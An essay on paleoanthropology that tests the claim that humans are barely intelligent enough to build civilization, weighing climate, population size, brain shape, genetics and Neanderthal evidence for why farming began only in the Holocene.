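The objection from timing came up in a 2025 forum discussion about raising human intelligence through genetics. One participant argued that human intelligence had been rising until recently, rather than settling at a stable level. The participant cited the growth of human brains and the saying that humans are the stupidest thing that could take off. If intelligence had stopped rising, the argument went, it would be a strange coincidence for it to have stopped at exactly the level needed for takeoff.

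Another participant replied that 10 to 13 separate groups had started farming within a few thousand years, after people had lived in the Fertile Crescent for 40,000 to 50,000 years without doing so. Isolated populations don't all become cleverer at once, and if they had, there should be traces in their genes. The participant preferred an explanation credited to the archaeologist Peter Bellwood, in which a more stable climate made farming possible in many regions at roughly the same time. On this view, humans had been clever enough to farm long before they started, and had probably kept getting cleverer in the meantime.

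The defender agreed that the end of the ice age was the immediate trigger but still thought the claim held. Apes evolved into humans over periods of 100,000 to 10 million years, while the last ice age lasted only from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago, so it could have delayed civilization only during the last small part of that history. The defender also asked why, if human intelligence had been stable for a long time, nobody built a civilization before the ice age began.

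The objector agreed that this was a fair question and offered two possible answers. People before the ice age may have been almost able to farm, and become able to after another 100,000 years of gradual evolution. Or selection may have changed during the ice age, possibly when the human population shrank to a small number. The objector added that the change that made farming possible might not have been a bigger brain.

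The defender's reply works for the loose version of the claim. A delay of about 100,000 years adds at most 0.25 to 0.4 standard deviations of intelligence, so humans could have waited through the whole ice age to start farming and still be close to the minimum.

But the reply considers only the most recent ice age, and repeated ice ages could have put us much further above the minimum than the last one alone. For the past million years, ice ages have recurred roughly every 100,000 years, and periods as warm as the present have taken up perhaps a tenth of the time. If farming was possible only in those warm periods, the average hazard was about a tenth of what it would have been on a planet that was always mild. In the hazard model, this raises the typical level of intelligence at takeoff by 1 standard deviation if the hazard rises tenfold with each standard deviation of intelligence, and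 by 3.3 if it doubles.

Defenders who make this reply also give up the most appealing part of the original argument, that civilization began almost as soon as our ancestors were clever enough. If the climate determined when farming began, its invention 12,000 years ago doesn't show that people had only just become able to farm. Defenders then have to rely on the fact that people didn't farm in earlier warm periods, especially the last interglacial. Gradual evolution doesn't obviously explain this, because a rise of 0.25 to 0.4 standard deviations in intelligence would only about double the yearly chance of farming starting, even if that chance rises tenfold with each standard deviation.

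### The delays after farming began

Climate can't explain the next two delays as easily. The Fertile Crescent had farms for about 6,500 years before it had cities, and cities existed for more than 5,000 years before the Industrial Revolution. Selection may have changed human abilities after farming began, but there is little reason to think that people needed to evolve greater intelligence before each stage.

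People spent part of the first delay solving practical problems. A city needs food that will last through bad years. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, the essay that dates takeoff to Ur, traces grain storage from crude stone-lined pits around 9500 BC to purpose-built stores with raised floors around 6000 BC, which could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years or more. People also had to develop a mix of crops, so that one disease or drought would not starve everyone, as well as irrigation and ways to keep the soil fertile.

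Other societies stayed at one stage for thousands of years. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages and made huge amounts of pottery by 11,000 years ago, but had no clearly domesticated plants until about 3,000 years ago. People in California never took up maize, although their neighbours in the drier Southwest grew it with irrigation. The same irrigation methods have since worked in California with modest changes. New Guineans farmed for at least 7,000 years without building cities or developing writing.

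At the long-run rates, intelligence rises by less than 0.03 standard deviations in 7,000 years, so delays of this length do not weaken the loose version of the claim. They do make it unreliable to infer a society's abilities from its achievements. An observer who visited the Fertile Crescent 8,000 years ago would have found farming villages but no cities, and could easily have concluded that the villagers were not clever enough to build one.

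The delay before industry looks even longer when measured in lives instead of years. Tens of billions of people lived and died in farming societies before any of those societies industrialized. By the usual estimates, several times as many people were born between the first farms and the first factories as in all the time before farming. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, points out that farmers were still spreading onto new land when industry changed the basis of production.

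## The earlier warm period in which nobody farmed

The last interglacial, a warm period from roughly 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, provides the best evidence for the claim. *Homo sapiens* had already existed for about 170,000 years when it began, and the climate was at least as warm as today's, yet archaeologists have found no sign that anyone farmed. If only the ice-age climate kept people from farming until 12,000 years ago, they should have been able to farm during this earlier warm period. The claim offers a simple explanation, that people were not yet clever enough.

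### How the two warm periods compare

*Enhanced climate instability in the North Atlantic and southern Europe* (Tzedakis, Drysdale and colleagues, 2018) dates the warm period in southern Europe to between 129,000 and 116,000 years ago, slightly longer than the Holocene has lasted so far. The usual estimate puts the sea 6 to 9 metres above its present level, although *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* cites two studies from the Bahamas that put it only 1 to 4 metres higher. Average global temperatures were similar to today's or up to 2°C higher, and the air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than at the start of the Holocene. Cold and a shortage of carbon dioxide therefore can't explain why nobody farmed.

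Unstable weather might partly explain why nobody farmed. Tzedakis and colleagues compared pollen and sea temperatures in mud from the sea floor off Portugal with the chemistry of four stalagmites from an Italian cave. They found seven dry spells in southern Europe, centred 1,500 to 2,300 years apart. Six lasted 600 to 800 years, and the last lasted 1,500. Records from as far east as Turkey show similar swings, and the climate varied more than it has in the Holocene.

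That left only about 1,000 years of wetter weather between dry spells, whereas farming villages in the Fertile Crescent took about 4,000 years to develop. But the drops in rainfall were small, and early Holocene farmers survived a sharp cold spell about 8,200 years ago. European records are also a poor guide to the weather in most of Africa, where nearly all *Homo sapiens* lived.

### Where people lived

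Skeletons from the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel show that some *Homo sapiens* lived at the western end of the Fertile Crescent 120,000 to 100,000 years ago. The species had not yet settled most of Europe and Asia, and nobody lived in Australia or the Americas. By the start of the Holocene, people lived on every continent except Antarctica and, by common estimates, numbered a few million.

Genomes give a rough idea of how many people lived during the last interglacial. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced DNA from 28 people who lived in southern Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. From the best-preserved genomes, they estimated the effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding adults needed to account for a population's genetic diversity. In southern Africa,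 it peaked at about 30,000 around 200,000 years ago, then fell to about 10,000 by the coldest part of the last ice age, 20,000 years ago.

The real numbers were probably several times higher. The estimate can also be too high when a population is divided into groups that rarely mix. Still, these figures give no reason to think that southern Africa had fewer people in the last interglacial than it had shortly before farming began elsewhere. The world as a whole probably had far fewer people then, mainly because *Homo sapiens* had settled so little of it.

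### Skulls and brains

The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Their faces were much like ours, and their brains, at around 1,400 cubic centimetres, were within the size range of living people's. But their braincases were long and low rather than round like ours. According to *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*, modern features appeared piecemeal among early *Homo sapiens*, and fossils from different parts of Africa vary a good deal.

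Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz studied this change in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018). They scanned 20 fossil skulls and made digital casts of the space inside. The younger the skull, the closer its shape was to ours, and only skulls less than 35,000 years old were fully modern. The parietal lobes, which help with planning, memory and tool use, and the cerebellum, which is involved in movement and language, bulged most. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) reports the team's view that the brain reached its modern organization between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

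This timing fits the claim well, since it would mean that the brain changed after the last interglacial and before farming. But according to Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), four of the skulls were between 120,000 and 115,000 years old, and the next oldest was only 36,000 years old. The change could have happened at any point in between, quickly or slowly.

The brain may not have caused the change. A child's brain almost stops growing at about five or six, while the face and the base of the skull keep growing into adulthood, so if early *Homo sapiens* had differently shaped brains, the difference should already show in children. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, reconstructed the skull of a child of six or seven who died about 160,000 years ago at Herto in Ethiopia, and compared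 it and the skulls of two children from Skhul and Qafzeh with those of living children. The insides of the fossil children's braincases did not differ significantly from modern ones, but those of the fossil adults clearly did. Zollikofer and colleagues concluded that large faces had pulled the adult skulls into a longer shape, and that the brain itself had changed little.

Neubauer had rejected an earlier version of this explanation in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, arguing that modern faces appeared long before round braincases. Zollikofer and colleagues' measurements suggest an answer to this objection, because early faces were close to ours in shape but considerably larger. But their evidence includes only three children, all near the edge of the modern range, and the adults from Herto and Qafzeh were outside that range even after adjusting for face size.

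Neither side has shown that a rounder brain is more intelligent. Neubauer says that a change in the brain's shape does not necessarily mean that functions such as language changed. The skulls are consistent with a late improvement in ability but are weak evidence for it.

### Pigment, beads and tools

Archaeologists have also tried to date the start of modern thinking from the things people made. The table lists some of the best-known African finds and their approximate dates.

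| Find | Place | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment, and obsidian carried at least 25 kilometres | Olorgesailie, Kenya | 300,000 |
| Stone heated to make it easier to shape | Pinnacle Point, South Africa | 164,000 |
| Shell beads | Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | 142,000 or more |
| Workshop for making ochre paint | Blombos Cave, South Africa | 100,000 |
| Ochre engraved with regular patterns | Blombos Cave | 77,000 |
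| Abstract drawing | Blombos Cave | 73,000 |

The first three are older than the last interglacial. The beads had no use except as decoration or as a signal to other people. Excavators in Morocco reported them only in 2021. New finds can only make a behaviour's earliest known date older, so the known dates are probably too late.

The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that a genetic mutation about 50,000 years ago changed the brain and made modern culture possible. If he was right, nobody could have built a civilization in the last interglacial. *The mystery of language evolution* supports a fairly late change with other evidence, that early humans improved their tools only now and then and that the constant innovation typical of modern people appeared well after the first *Homo sapiens*.

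In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The Revolution That Wasn't* that most of the behaviours on Klein's list had appeared in Africa much earlier, at different times and in different places. They thought there seemed to be a revolution largely because researchers had studied Europe, where *Homo sapiens* arrived late and brought many of these behaviours with them. *Q&A*, an introduction to the evolution of language, adds that people had spread well beyond Africa by about 70,000 years ago, so it is hard to see how a later mutation could have reached everyone.

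Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the newer evidence in 2023. They found neither a sudden revolution nor a steady build-up across the continent. Innovations appeared in some regions and not others, and only some of them lasted. They thought this patchiness reflected population size and contact between populations more than any change in the brain. If people had gained a new ability, the innovations it produced should have spread and lasted.

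### The argument from shared ancestry

Living people provide a way to date human abilities without relying on skulls or beads. The argument has four steps.

1. Children from every living population can learn to read, calculate, farm and live in cities if they grow up among people who do.
2. If every branch of a family tree has an ability, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestors had it.
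3. The oldest split among living populations separated the ancestors of the Khoe-San peoples of southern Africa from the ancestors of everyone else.
4. The ability is therefore at least as old as that split.

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, applied this reasoning to language. They collected 15 genetic studies that dated the split to between 53,000 and 210,000 years ago, and took a median of about 135,000, give or take 20,000. Because all of the world's 7,000 or so languages are built in broadly similar ways, they concluded that people had the capacity for language by the time of the split at the latest. The median date is just before the last interglacial, and its margin of error extends well into it.

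Jakobsson and colleagues put the split much earlier, at 310,000 to 240,000 years ago. Living Khoe-San people have mixed with other populations, which can make a split look more recent than it was. Even in a group chosen for having mixed least, about a fifth of the ancestry came from outside. Jakobsson and colleagues based their date on seven well-preserved ancient genomes that show no sign of this mixing, which makes the older date more convincing. However, Miyagawa and colleagues had called a previous estimate of 300,000 years implausible. If the older date is right, people could learn everything civilization requires at least 110,000 years before the last interglacial began.

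It also weakens another of Miyagawa and colleagues' proposals, that language triggered the routine use of symbols about 100,000 years ago. If the capacity for language is at least 240,000 years old, it would have taken at least 140,000 years to have this effect. Dediu and Levinson (2013) go further in *On the antiquity of language*, arguing that people have had something like modern language for half a million years, since before our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals.

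#### Could the ability have spread later?

The argument fails if a new ability evolved in one population after the split and spread to the others through interbreeding. Jakobsson and colleagues found no sign that outside ancestry reached southern Africa before about 1,400 years ago, and their comparisons suggest that little or none arrived during at least the previous 150,000 years.

The more recent mixing can't have supplied a missing ability either. If a necessary genetic variant had arrived with a fifth of the population's ancestry, and one copy was enough, more than 60% of people would lack it today. But everyone can learn language. A change that began in southern Africa is harder to rule out, because people from there may have moved north and mixed with others as early as 70,000 years ago. The change would then have had to spread through nearly all the rest of humanity, some of whom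 were already leaving Africa.

#### Could it have evolved more than once?

Separate populations can also change in the same direction. For example, adults everywhere now have smaller faces and rounder braincases than anyone had at the time of the split. Zollikofer and colleagues suggest that changes in diet and way of life may be responsible. Intelligence could also have risen in several places if language and complex tools made it an advantage everywhere. The shared-ancestry argument therefore shows only that people probably didn't need a new ability before they could take part in a civilization, not that average ability has stayed the same.

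The search for a decisive mutation has gone badly so far. One candidate was a variant of the gene *TKTL1* that increases the production of brain cells in the frontal lobe. Geneticists thought that 99.97% of copies in modern humans were the new variant, while Neanderthals had the old one. But 32% of copies in living Khoe-San people are the old variant, so having it is clearly not an obstacle to a modern mind.

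Jakobsson and colleagues also looked for protein changes that all the *Homo sapiens* in their sample shared and that Neanderthals and their relatives lacked. The genes with these changes were unusually likely to affect the kidneys, perhaps because saving water mattered on the dry savanna. The researchers suggest that many different combinations of genes can produce a modern human. Changes in how genes are switched on and off might have mattered more to the brain than changes in proteins.

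#### Learning is easier than inventing

The most serious gap in the argument is that learning to farm from a teacher takes less ability than inventing farming. People in the last interglacial might have been able to live in a civilization but been very unlikely to start one, and Bostrom's claim is about starting one.

The inventors of farming can help fill this gap. West Africans domesticated pearl millet independently of the farmers in the Fertile Crescent, and Jakobsson and colleagues date the split between western and eastern Africans to between 150,000 and 200,000 years ago. The first farmers of the Fertile Crescent descended from people more closely related to the eastern branch. If both groups inherited the ability to invent farming from their common ancestors, it too is older than the last interglacial. This version of the argument is weaker because western and eastern Africans had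 far more opportunity to mix with each other after they separated than either had with southern Africans.

### The fatty-acid gene

*How minimal is our intelligence?* attributes the absence of civilization in the Fertile Crescent 130,000 years ago to a missing gene unrelated to intelligence. The brain needs a fatty acid called DHA, which, according to the essay, people originally had to get from fish in the lakes and rivers of central Africa. About 80,000 years ago, they evolved a gene that let them make DHA from other foods, so they could cross the dry north and reach the Fertile Crescent. The essay argues that this alone is enough to explain the delay.

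The source was probably Mathias, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive Evolution of the FADS Gene Cluster within Africa*. They studied genes that help convert fats from plants into DHA and related fats, and found that a more efficient version had spread through almost all Africans. They suggested that it helped people expand across the continent. They dated this to 85,000 years ago, but with a margin of error of 84,000 years either way, so the date could easily fall before the last interglacial.

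Later work has weakened the explanation further. Harris, Ruczinski and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Hominin Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Metabolism*, estimated that the efficient version is about 688,000 years old, more than twice the age of our species. It could still have become common much later, but people did not need it to leave Africa. Mathieson (2020), in *Limited Evidence for Selection at the FADS Locus in Native American Populations*, examined DNA from 16 people who lived in Europe and northern Asia during the ice age and found that 28 of their 32 copies of the gene region were the old, less efficient type. The skeletons from Skhul and Qafzeh also show that people had reached the edge of the Fertile Crescent well before the essay's date of 80,000 years ago.

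The Americas provide the clearest evidence against the essay's explanation. Nearly all Native Americans inherited only the less efficient version, yet they independently invented farming, cities and writing, so the efficient version can't be a requirement for civilization.

The essay also overestimates how many people hunting and gathering could support. It says the San lived at one person per acre, which is about 250 per square kilometre. Foragers in such dry country usually live at well under one person per square kilometre. The essay's broader conclusion, that people with modern brains might not have built a civilization much sooner, doesn't depend on either mistake.

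### Why nobody farmed

One warm period without farming is less surprising than it sounds. In the Holocene, people independently began farming at least twice in the areas where *Homo sapiens* had lived during the last interglacial, once in the Fertile Crescent and once in sub-Saharan Africa. Some archaeologists count several African origins, which could bring the total to four. If farming begins at random, at a constant rate that averages n origins per warm period, the chance of a warm period with none is e^(−n).

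| Assumption about the last interglacial | Chance of no farming if n = 2 in the Holocene | Chance of no farming if n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, same number of people | 14% | 2% |
| Ability 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations lower | 36 to 50% | 13 to 25% |
| Same ability, one tenth as many people | 82% | 67% |

The second row assumes that intelligence rose over the next 115,000 years at the long-run rate estimated from brain volume, and that each standard deviation multiplies the hazard by ten. The third assumes that the hazard is proportional to population. The lack of farming is a few times more likely if people were slightly less able than if they were just like us. But a smaller population explains it better, without any difference in ability.

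The main explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet able | Important changes in brain genes after 115,000 years ago | A genome from the last interglacial |
| Too few people | Small, scattered groups whose inventions often disappeared | Better counts of sites and estimates of population |
| Too little accumulated knowledge | Tools for harvesting, grinding and storing plants developed long before farming | Camps where people had plenty of wild grain but no such tools |
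| Wrong places | Few people lived near plants worth farming | More sites in the Fertile Crescent from the middle of the warm period |
| Evidence lost | Brief, local farming that left few traces | Charred domesticated grain in a securely dated layer |

Few people lived where wheat and barley grew wild during the last interglacial, and the skeletons from Skhul and Qafzeh date from the end of that warm period or later. This explains why nobody farmed in the Fertile Crescent but not why nobody farmed in Africa. The last interglacial lasted almost twice as long as sub-Saharan Africans took to begin farming in the Holocene, which was less than 7,000 years.

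In the last interglacial, a few families could have planted crops for a century without leaving anything for archaeologists to find. Farming that spread, as it usually did in the Holocene, would be much harder to miss. Plant remains can survive from that long ago. Excavators at Border Cave in South Africa found charred edible roots about 170,000 years old. The sea was also higher in the last interglacial than it is now, so much of the shoreline from its warmest centuries is dry land today, unlike the many ice-age camps that rising seas have drowned.

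People may not have farmed in the earlier warm period because there were too few of them or because they knew too little. These explanations are hard to separate, since small groups may also be worse at keeping what they learn, and the patchy record of African inventions fits both. New Guinea's settlers arrived with only the skills of 50,000 years ago, yet their descendants began farming on their own. Either farming required little that people didn't already know 50,000 years ago, or New Guineans worked out the rest for themselves.

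One possible explanation is that people in the last interglacial were not yet able to farm. A small, gradual rise in ability since then fits all the evidence so far. A sudden new capacity is much less likely, because populations had already split, and it would have had to spread between them or evolve separately in each. The most direct test would be a genome from someone who lived in that period, but heat destroys DNA, and the oldest *Homo sapiens* genomes yet recovered are only about 45,000 years old. Even with an older genome, geneticists would have to know which variants to look for, and they were wrong about *TKTL1* because they had studied too few Africans.

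## Neanderthals, who had large brains and built no cities

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, and as far east as the Altai mountains of Siberia, from at least 430,000 until about 40,000 years ago. Their ancestors separated from ours some 600,000 years ago, and the last of them died about 28,000 years before anyone farmed. If they never reached takeoff because they were slightly less intelligent than we are, the threshold must be just below the intelligence of *Homo sapiens*, which supports Bostrom's claim. If they were our equals, a species capable of takeoff went a very long time without it, which weakens the premise that takeoff comes soon after a species crosses the threshold.

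### Brain size

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives these brain volumes, in cubic centimetres.

| Group | Average | Range | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 1,172 to 1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* before the Holocene | 1,499 | 1,285 to 1,775 | 29 |
| Living people | 1,330 | 1,250 to 1,730 | More than 500 |

The range for living people looks too narrow, because with the standard deviation of 124 cubic centimetres that Gingerich found, about a quarter would have brains smaller than 1,250. The averages are more useful. Neanderthals had larger brains than we do, but smaller than the *Homo sapiens* of their own time. *Human Remains from the Pleistocene-Holocene Transition of Southwest China* gives an average of 1,556 for the people of Skhul and Qafzeh. Neanderthals also had heavier bodies than ours, according to *Ribcage measurements indicate greater lung capacity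 in Neanderthals and Lower Pleistocene hominins*, so their brains were slightly smaller than ours relative to body size.

These differences are too small to rank the species by intelligence. If the weak correlation between brain volume and IQ among living people also applied across species, Neanderthals would average two or three IQ points below early *Homo sapiens* and two or three above us.

### What Neanderthals made and did

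About 200,000 years ago, Neanderthals at Campitello in Italy coated stone flakes with birch bark tar, probably to fix them to handles. Archaeologists long assumed that making tar required heating bark with very little air, which takes planning. In 2019, a team led by Patrick Schmidt showed that burning bark beside a smooth stone leaves tar on the stone that can simply be scraped off. Four years later, Schmidt's team compared the chemistry of two lumps of Neanderthal tar from Königsaue in Germany with tar made in various ways, and concluded that the Neanderthals had used a more difficult underground method. The team took this as evidence of cumulative culture, since probably nobody invented the whole process at once.

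Neanderthals used fire, but archaeologists disagree about how many of them could light one. In December 2025, excavators at Barnham in England reported baked clay, heat-cracked handaxes and two pieces of iron pyrite from about 400,000 years ago. Pyrite gives off sparks when struck with flint and is rare in the area, so someone probably brought it there to start fires. The excavators found no human bones at Barnham, and they attribute the fires to early Neanderthals because of a skull of similar age from elsewhere in England. But two French caves have many traces of fire from warm periods and few from cold ones, so some archaeologists infer that the Neanderthals there depended on wildfires, which are more common in warm weather.

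Their hunting is much less controversial. Around 125,000 years ago, Neanderthals at Neumark-Nord in Germany butchered more than 70 elephants, some weighing over 10 tonnes. One such animal could have fed 25 people for three months, so they must have preserved the meat, gathered in large groups or wasted much of it. In 2025, researchers reported that Neanderthals at the same lakes had also smashed the bones of at least 172 large animals, apparently to boil out the fat.

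The evidence for art is harder to judge. Neanderthals used red and black pigments, but pigments also have practical uses, such as treating hides. In three Spanish caves, mineral crusts over red paint gave dates of more than 64,000 years, well before *Homo sapiens* settled in Spain. Critics reply that water can wash uranium out of such crusts and make them seem older than they are. Finger marks in the French cave of La Roche-Cotard are probably better evidence, because sediment had sealed the entrance by about 57,000 years ago. Neanderthals also built rings from some 400 pieces of stalagmite deep inside another French cave, Bruniquel, about 176,000 years ago, for reasons that remain unknown.

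Several Neanderthals survived serious disabilities. A man from Shanidar in Iraq lived into his forties with a withered arm, poor hearing and probably only one working eye. Many archaeologists infer that others looked after him, while sceptics point out that badly injured apes sometimes survive without help. Neanderthals also treated their dead in different ways. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible burial at Spy, which some researchers dispute, and signs of cannibalism at Goyet, both in Belgium.

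For most of this time, *Homo sapiens* did nothing obviously cleverer than Neanderthals did. Excavators at Tinshemet Cave in Israel reported in 2025 that different human groups in the region made the same kinds of tools, used ochre and buried their dead in similar ways between 130,000 and 80,000 years ago. By 40,000 years ago, however, *Homo sapiens* had crossed the sea to Australia and carved figurines and flutes, achievements that no undisputed Neanderthal find matches. Since *Homo sapiens* probably had modern abilities long before then, the difference could reflect what each species had learned rather than how intelligent it was.

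### Brain proportions and growth

The main anatomical argument for a difference in ability concerns the cerebellum. In *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018) averaged brain scans from 1,185 living people and digitally stretched the average brain to fit the skulls of four Neanderthals and four early *Homo sapiens*. In the reconstructed Neanderthal brains, the cerebellum averaged 12.7% of the volume of the cerebrum, the main part of the brain, compared with 13.5% in early *Homo sapiens*.

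Four skulls per species is a very small sample, and the Neanderthal from Amud in Israel had a higher ratio than any of the four early *Homo sapiens*. The method also assumes that a Neanderthal brain was a stretched version of ours. Kochiyama and colleagues found that living people with a relatively large cerebellum did better on several mental tests, but the strongest relationship corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.13.

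In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of measurement to living Chinese and American people. In 9 of 13 brain regions, these two groups differed more from each other than Neanderthals did from early *Homo sapiens*. The differences between Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* predicted a gap in mental ability of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points. Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 study, said in *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* (Cottier, 2026) that even a small average difference could matter over many generations.

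The estimate of 0.14 is less reassuring than it sounds because it relies on the kind of weak correlation that implies *Australopithecus* was only about 26 IQ points below us. A method that so badly underestimates a large gap between species could easily miss a moderate one.

Neanderthal brains also grew into a different shape. *The shape of the human language-ready brain* attributes our round braincases to a pattern of growth that Neanderthals lacked. This growth happens at an age when the brain largely determines the shape of the skull. Neanderthals may have differed less from us in how fast they grew. A Neanderthal boy from El Sidrón in Spain, who died at nearly eight, had a brain about seven eighths of adult size, and his skeleton was maturing about as fast as a modern child's. Nobody has shown that either difference affected intelligence.

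### Gene variants that Neanderthals lacked

Geneticists can look for a difference more directly by testing gene variants that almost all living people carry and Neanderthals did not. The best-known is the *TKTL1* variant that many Khoe-San people lack. It changes one building block of a protein. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues compared the modern and Neanderthal versions in animals, human brain tissue and brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The modern version led to more of the cells that produce neurons. In mice, it also led to more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, according to *Fundamental Neurochemistry Review*. Pinson and colleagues suggested that it had helped our frontal lobes expand.

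If the effect were that strong, living people with the old version should have noticeably different brains. In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025) searched the genes of about 450,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health database, and found 62 carriers. Five unrelated carriers had had brain scans. The size and thickness of their frontal lobes fell mostly within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar people without the variant. Many of the 30 carriers with matched data on education had degrees, including four of the nine men. The gene is on the X chromosome, of which men have only one, so those men had no modern copy to compensate.

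These samples make a large effect unlikely, but they are far too small to rule out a modest one. Molz and colleagues also checked 37 other changes that geneticists had thought all living people shared, and found people who still carry the old version for 17 of them.

The evidence for *NOVA1*, a gene that affects how brain cells process genetic instructions, has a worse problem. *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models* describes the original experiment, in which researchers edited human stem cells to carry the Neanderthal version of the gene and grew them into organoids. The edited organoids were smaller and bumpier than unedited ones, their cells multiplied more slowly, and the activity of 277 genes changed.

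A later team repeated the edit with a more precise technique. *Efficient high-precision homology-directed repair-dependent genome editing by HDRobust* reports that the standard method left 69% of the tested cell lines with an abnormal number of copies of the gene, compared with 3% for the new one. Organoids from the cleanly edited cells had normal size and shape, so accidental damage may have caused the original result. However, the repeat used a different stem cell line, and the first team measured more than size and shape.

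In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) gave mice the modern human version of the gene *NOVA1*, which slightly changed their calls. Molz and colleagues point out that nobody has tested the speech of people who carry the old version. According to *From fossils to mind*, Neanderthals did share our changes to *FOXP2*, a gene that people need for normal speech.

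Even a successful experiment of this kind would not measure Neanderthals' intelligence. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them slightly, and a variant's effect can depend on the rest of the genome. Geneticists estimate such effects by comparing living people who have different versions, which is almost impossible when nearly everyone has the same one.

Gene variants inherited from Neanderthals are no better a guide. National Geographic's *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (2026) describes one linked to a smaller occipital lobe, the visual region at the back of the brain, although Neanderthals' occipital lobes were larger than ours. The inherited variants are also a biased sample. *Effects of introgressed Neanderthal alleles on present-day brain morphology* concludes that the Neanderthal variants responsible for the main differences in brain anatomy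 have largely disappeared from living people.

### Small and scattered populations

Neanderthals were rare. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues sequenced the genome of a woman from Goyet who lived about 45,000 years ago, and found that her two copies of each chromosome differed at about 1.5 in every 10,000 positions. In a population of constant size, this figure should equal 4Nμ, where N is the effective population size and μ is the mutation rate per generation. With a typical rate of 1.25 in 100 million, N is about 3,000. The same calculation gives roughly 14,000 to 20,000 for living people. Even if the actual number of Neanderthals was several times higher than 3,000, they had few people to make discoveries and few neighbours to learn them from.

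Some Neanderthal groups were tiny. Neanderthals from two caves in the Altai had long stretches of DNA in which both copies were identical, a sign that their parents were close relatives. The woman from Goyet did not have unusually many such stretches, and her neighbours in Belgium belonged to a connected regional population. Isolation is harder to establish in other cases. Two Neanderthals, from Couvin in Belgium and Mandrin in France, belonged to a maternal line that had split long before from the line of most late Neanderthals. Radiocarbon dates place them around 50,000 years ago, which would mean their line had survived alongside the others, but estimates from DNA alone put both at more than 100,000 years old.

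Climate repeatedly reduced the Neanderthal population. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) combined maternal DNA from 59 Neanderthals with a database of archaeological sites. They concluded that Neanderthals had retreated during a very cold period, mainly to south-western France, and that a single maternal line spread from there across Europe about 65,000 years ago. Neanderthal numbers fell sharply again between about 44,500 and 42,000 years ago. Repeated collapses like these could have kept Neanderthals from accumulating knowledge, whatever their ability.

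### Why they disappeared

*Homo sapiens* reached north-western Europe about 47,000 years ago, and Neanderthals were gone some 7,000 years later. Several models produce the same outcome without any difference in ability, so the Neanderthals' disappearance does not by itself show that *Homo sapiens* was more intelligent.

In 2019, a team led by Krist Vaesen simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people with no competitors. Inbreeding alone drove only the smallest populations extinct. When the team added the difficulty of finding mates in sparse populations and random variation in births and deaths, populations of every size could die out within 10,000 years. Genetic decline was probably not the main cause of the Neanderthals' extinction, since Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no build-up of harmful mutations in late Neanderthals.

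Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in 2017 that random replacement could also be enough to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. In their model, bands die out at random, and a neighbouring band of either species takes over the empty territory. Neither species has an advantage, so each one's chance of ending up with all the land equals its starting share of the bands. If Neanderthals made up a tenth of the bands, they would disappear nine times out of ten, and a steady flow of migrants from Africa would make their disappearance almost certain.

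Schoenemann favours genetic swamping, in which a large population absorbs a small one through interbreeding. If newcomers supplied 1% of a Neanderthal population's parents in each generation, its Neanderthal ancestry would fall to about 2% in 10,000 years. But that population should include people of mixed descent, and none of the 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years with suitable DNA had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. By contrast, all 13 sequenced *Homo sapiens* from Europe and Asia who lived more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry. Perhaps children of mixed couples usually grew up among *Homo sapiens*.

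Ogihara accepts that swamping played a part but thinks a small mental advantage did too. If one species' population grows 2% faster per generation than the other's, the ratio between them changes about 170-fold in 7,000 years, so a small advantage could have been enough. That advantage could equally have come from better clothing, wider trade or higher fertility. There may be no single explanation, since the biologist Carles Lalueza-Fox, quoted in *The Last Neanderthals Weren't the Genetic Disasters We Thought* (Lee, 2026), believes that some Neanderthal populations declined slowly while others vanished abruptly.

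### What their failure to farm implies

Bostrom's claim depends more on why Neanderthals never farmed than on how they disappeared. They lived through about four major warm periods. In the Holocene, people invented farming independently only once within the Neanderthals' former range, in the Fertile Crescent. At a rate of one origin per warm period, the chance that Neanderthals would never farm is, as before, about 2% if they matched those people in ability and numbers. It is 67% if they had a tenth of the population. If they were also one standard deviation less intelligent, and each standard deviation changes the rate of inventing farming tenfold, the chance rises to 96%. Once we allow for their small population, their failure to farm is only about 1.4 times as likely if they were less intelligent as if they were our equals.

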